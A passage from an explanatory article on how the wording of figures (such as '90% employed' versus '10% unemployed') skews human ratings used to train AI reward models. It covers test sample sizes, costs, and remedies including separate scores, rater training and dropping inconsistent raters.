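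Showing each rater only one wording is simpler but requires far more raters. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 30, the developer would need about 565 raters for each wording, or 1,130 in all. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest this design for important datasets. A large project already under way would need no extra ratings, although someone would have to write the equivalent wordings. The design can reveal an average shift but not how much any individual rater's scores change with the wording.

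The unchanged items show how much of the variation has nothing to do with wording. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 25 points for reworded items and 20 for unchanged ones. If retest noise is the same for both, individual reactions to the wording have a standard deviation of:

√(25² − 20²) = 15

With an average shift of 5, about 37% of raters would then score the positive wording lower, ignoring noise. The estimate of 15 is based on 196 raters and one item of each kind, and the true figure could plausibly be from 9 to 19, so the developer should use several items.

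She also needs fewer raters if each one judges more pairs. With ten pairs per rater, she could detect the same 5-point shift with about 83 raters if each rater reacts the same way to every pair, or with little more than 20 if a rater's reactions to different pairs are unrelated. But the result would apply only to those ten pairs. To draw conclusions about wording in general, she would need many pairs on different subjects.

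A test can miss a real shift, so the developer should decide in advance how large a shift she can tolerate, for example by working out how many points it would take to reverse the ranking of two typical answers. With 196 raters, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. If her limit is 5 points and she measures a shift of 1, she can be fairly confident that the true shift is within the limit. If she measures 3, the true shift could be as high as 6.5, so she needs more data.

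The test should also separate a preference for positive figures from a sensible response to what they suggest. The developer could tell some raters that employment is normally 85%, which makes 90% unusually high, and others that it is normally 97%, which makes 90% unusually low. Suppose the first group scores "90% employed" 8 points above "10% unemployed", and the second group scores it 2 points above. The average gap of 5 points is a preference for the positive figure regardless of what it suggests. The 3 points by which each group differs from that average are a response to whether the figure gives the right impression. The developer would want to remove only the 5-point preference from the ratings.

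Ghafouri and colleagues estimate what such checks cost. In their example, five raters each score 2,000 items at 50 cents an item, which comes to $5,000. Repeating 5% of the items adds $250. They budget 15 to 25% extra for a programme that also tests rewordings, although their worked example comes to 7 to 10%. Full validation, with some ratings repeated after one or two weeks and interviews about how raters understood the questions, would add at least 50%. They recommend giving each rater 15 to 20 repeats, with at least 20 other items before each repeat.

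### Comparing the remedies

Training a reward model to score paraphrases alike does not change the human ratings. The remedies below change the ratings or which ones the developer uses.

| Remedy | What it can fix | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| State both figures in the reply | Reactions to seeing only one side | Longer replies | The order of the figures may still matter |
| Show raters both wordings together | Failure to notice that the facts are the same | More reading | Raters match their scores only to seem consistent |
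| Score content and wording separately | Wording effects hidden in an overall score | More questions per reply | Wording still affects the content score |
| Train raters | Raters applying different standards | Preparation and raters' time | Fatigue, or raters who only repeat the developer's views |
| Reword the rating question | An ambiguous question | Very little | Unintended changes in the answers |
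| Drop inconsistent raters | Careless or random answers | Repeated items and lost ratings | Losing people who respond to real differences |

A reply could state both figures by saying that 90% of the workforce would have jobs and 10% would not. Kühberger's full description of the disease problem similarly removed the framing effect, but his participants chose between programmes rather than rating replies. Training an assistant on such replies could also teach it to add a redundant second figure whenever it gives a percentage. Giving the usual level may be more useful, as in "90% employed, compared with 85% in a normal year", because the reader then doesn't have to infer that level from the wording.

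Showing raters both wordings together works well for questions of fact, especially if they see both before committing to an answer. It works less well for questions about slant, because a user normally sees only one reply, and a rater who has read both can no longer tell what impression either would leave by itself.

### Separate scores

Coyne mainly recommends dividing rating into separate dimensions and choosing a suitable role for raters on each. A developer could ask experts whether the employment figure is correct and a representative panel whether the reply is slanted. Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend separate scores, because a rater who gives one overall score may weigh accuracy against tone differently each time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists separate style labels as one remedy for a similar problem, raters' tendency to find longer answers more helpful.

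Suppose that both employment replies score 70 for content, while the positive one scores 80 for wording and the negative one 60. If the developer gives content a weight of 0.8 and wording 0.2, the overall scores are 72 and 68. The developer can see that the 4-point gap comes from wording and decide whether it is justified. If raters gave only an overall score, the same gap would look like a difference in quality.

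This works only if raters can ignore wording when they score content. The test above can check that, because the content scores should be the same for both wordings even when the wording scores differ.

### Training raters and rewording the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether training people or asking them a different question could bring their choices closer to the standard that a learning method assumes. Participants learned to drive a delivery vehicle around a grid, losing a point for each move, gaining one for each coin and earning 50 for reaching the destination. They then compared pairs of short paths.

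One natural way to judge such a path is to add up the points scored so far, and another is to ask how close the driver's decisions came to the best possible ones. A path that picks up a coin can score more so far than one that heads for the destination, even if heading for the destination is the better decision.

In the training experiment, ten people learned to apply the points standard, ten learned the decision standard and ten received no special training. Each person then judged 50 pairs. Both kinds of training brought people's choices significantly closer to the standard they had learned. In a follow-up, people trained on the delivery task judged paths in a new spaceship game. Training in the points standard carried over, but training in the decision standard produced no significant change. The researchers suspect fatigue, since the decision-standard group reported more trouble concentrating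 and following the standard.

Following the standard more closely didn't always improve what the computer learned. In the original task, the computer learned good driving less often from the choices of people trained in the points standard than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of recovering the scoring rule from such choices. In the spaceship game, training in the decision standard improved the learned driving even though it hadn't significantly changed how well people followed that standard. A developer who trains raters therefore needs to check the resulting reward model as well as the ratings.

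The researchers also tried changing only the question, with nine people in each group. Instead of asking which path people preferred, they asked one group which had "better immediate outcomes" and another which reflected "better decision-making". Both changes moved choices in the intended direction, but the effects were small and only the first was statistically significant.

In a further experiment, the map included tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places. The researchers asked ten people which path they would prefer "to start with", hoping to draw their attention to where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had scored. Choices didn't move significantly towards that standard but did move significantly towards the decision standard, which the researchers hadn't intended.

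With only nine or ten people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have strongly influenced these results. The new questions also asked for different things, so a change in the answers was appropriate and wasn't a framing effect. The study shows that training and questions can steer people's choices between paths on a grid, but not that either would make raters treat "90% employed" and "10% unemployed" alike.

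### Dropping inconsistent raters

A score based on 20 repeated items is an imprecise way to identify inconsistent raters. Suppose a developer drops everyone who gives matching answers on fewer than 15 of them. A rater who matches 80% of the time in the long run has about a 20% chance of being dropped, while one who matches only 70% of the time has about a 42% chance of staying. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend reviewing the ratings before excluding anyone and acknowledge that filtering may discard useful information.

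Screening raters for consistency across wordings is even riskier than screening them for consistency on identical items. Suppose employment is normally 97%, and only some raters know this. Those raters score "90% employed" lower than "10% unemployed" because the first wording makes a poor figure sound good, while some of the others score both the same. A developer who kept only the consistent raters would remove the people who had noticed the problem. She should therefore use identical items to find careless raters, and use reworded items only where she has already established that the rating shouldn't change.

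Conitzer and colleagues ask whether correcting for such effects assumes that people have "true" values behind their answers, and whether those values correspond to anything real. They also warn that a developer could use the correction as an excuse to remove inconvenient feedback. Giving some raters less weight also conflicts with a standard requirement of democratic voting, that every vote counts equally. Conitzer and colleagues leave open whether that requirement should apply to AI feedback, where some raters may have more experience than others.

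The requirement is hardest to set aside when raters are meant to represent the public. If people who are unsure about inflation and jobs change their answers more often, dropping them leaves only people with firm opinions, who don't represent the public.
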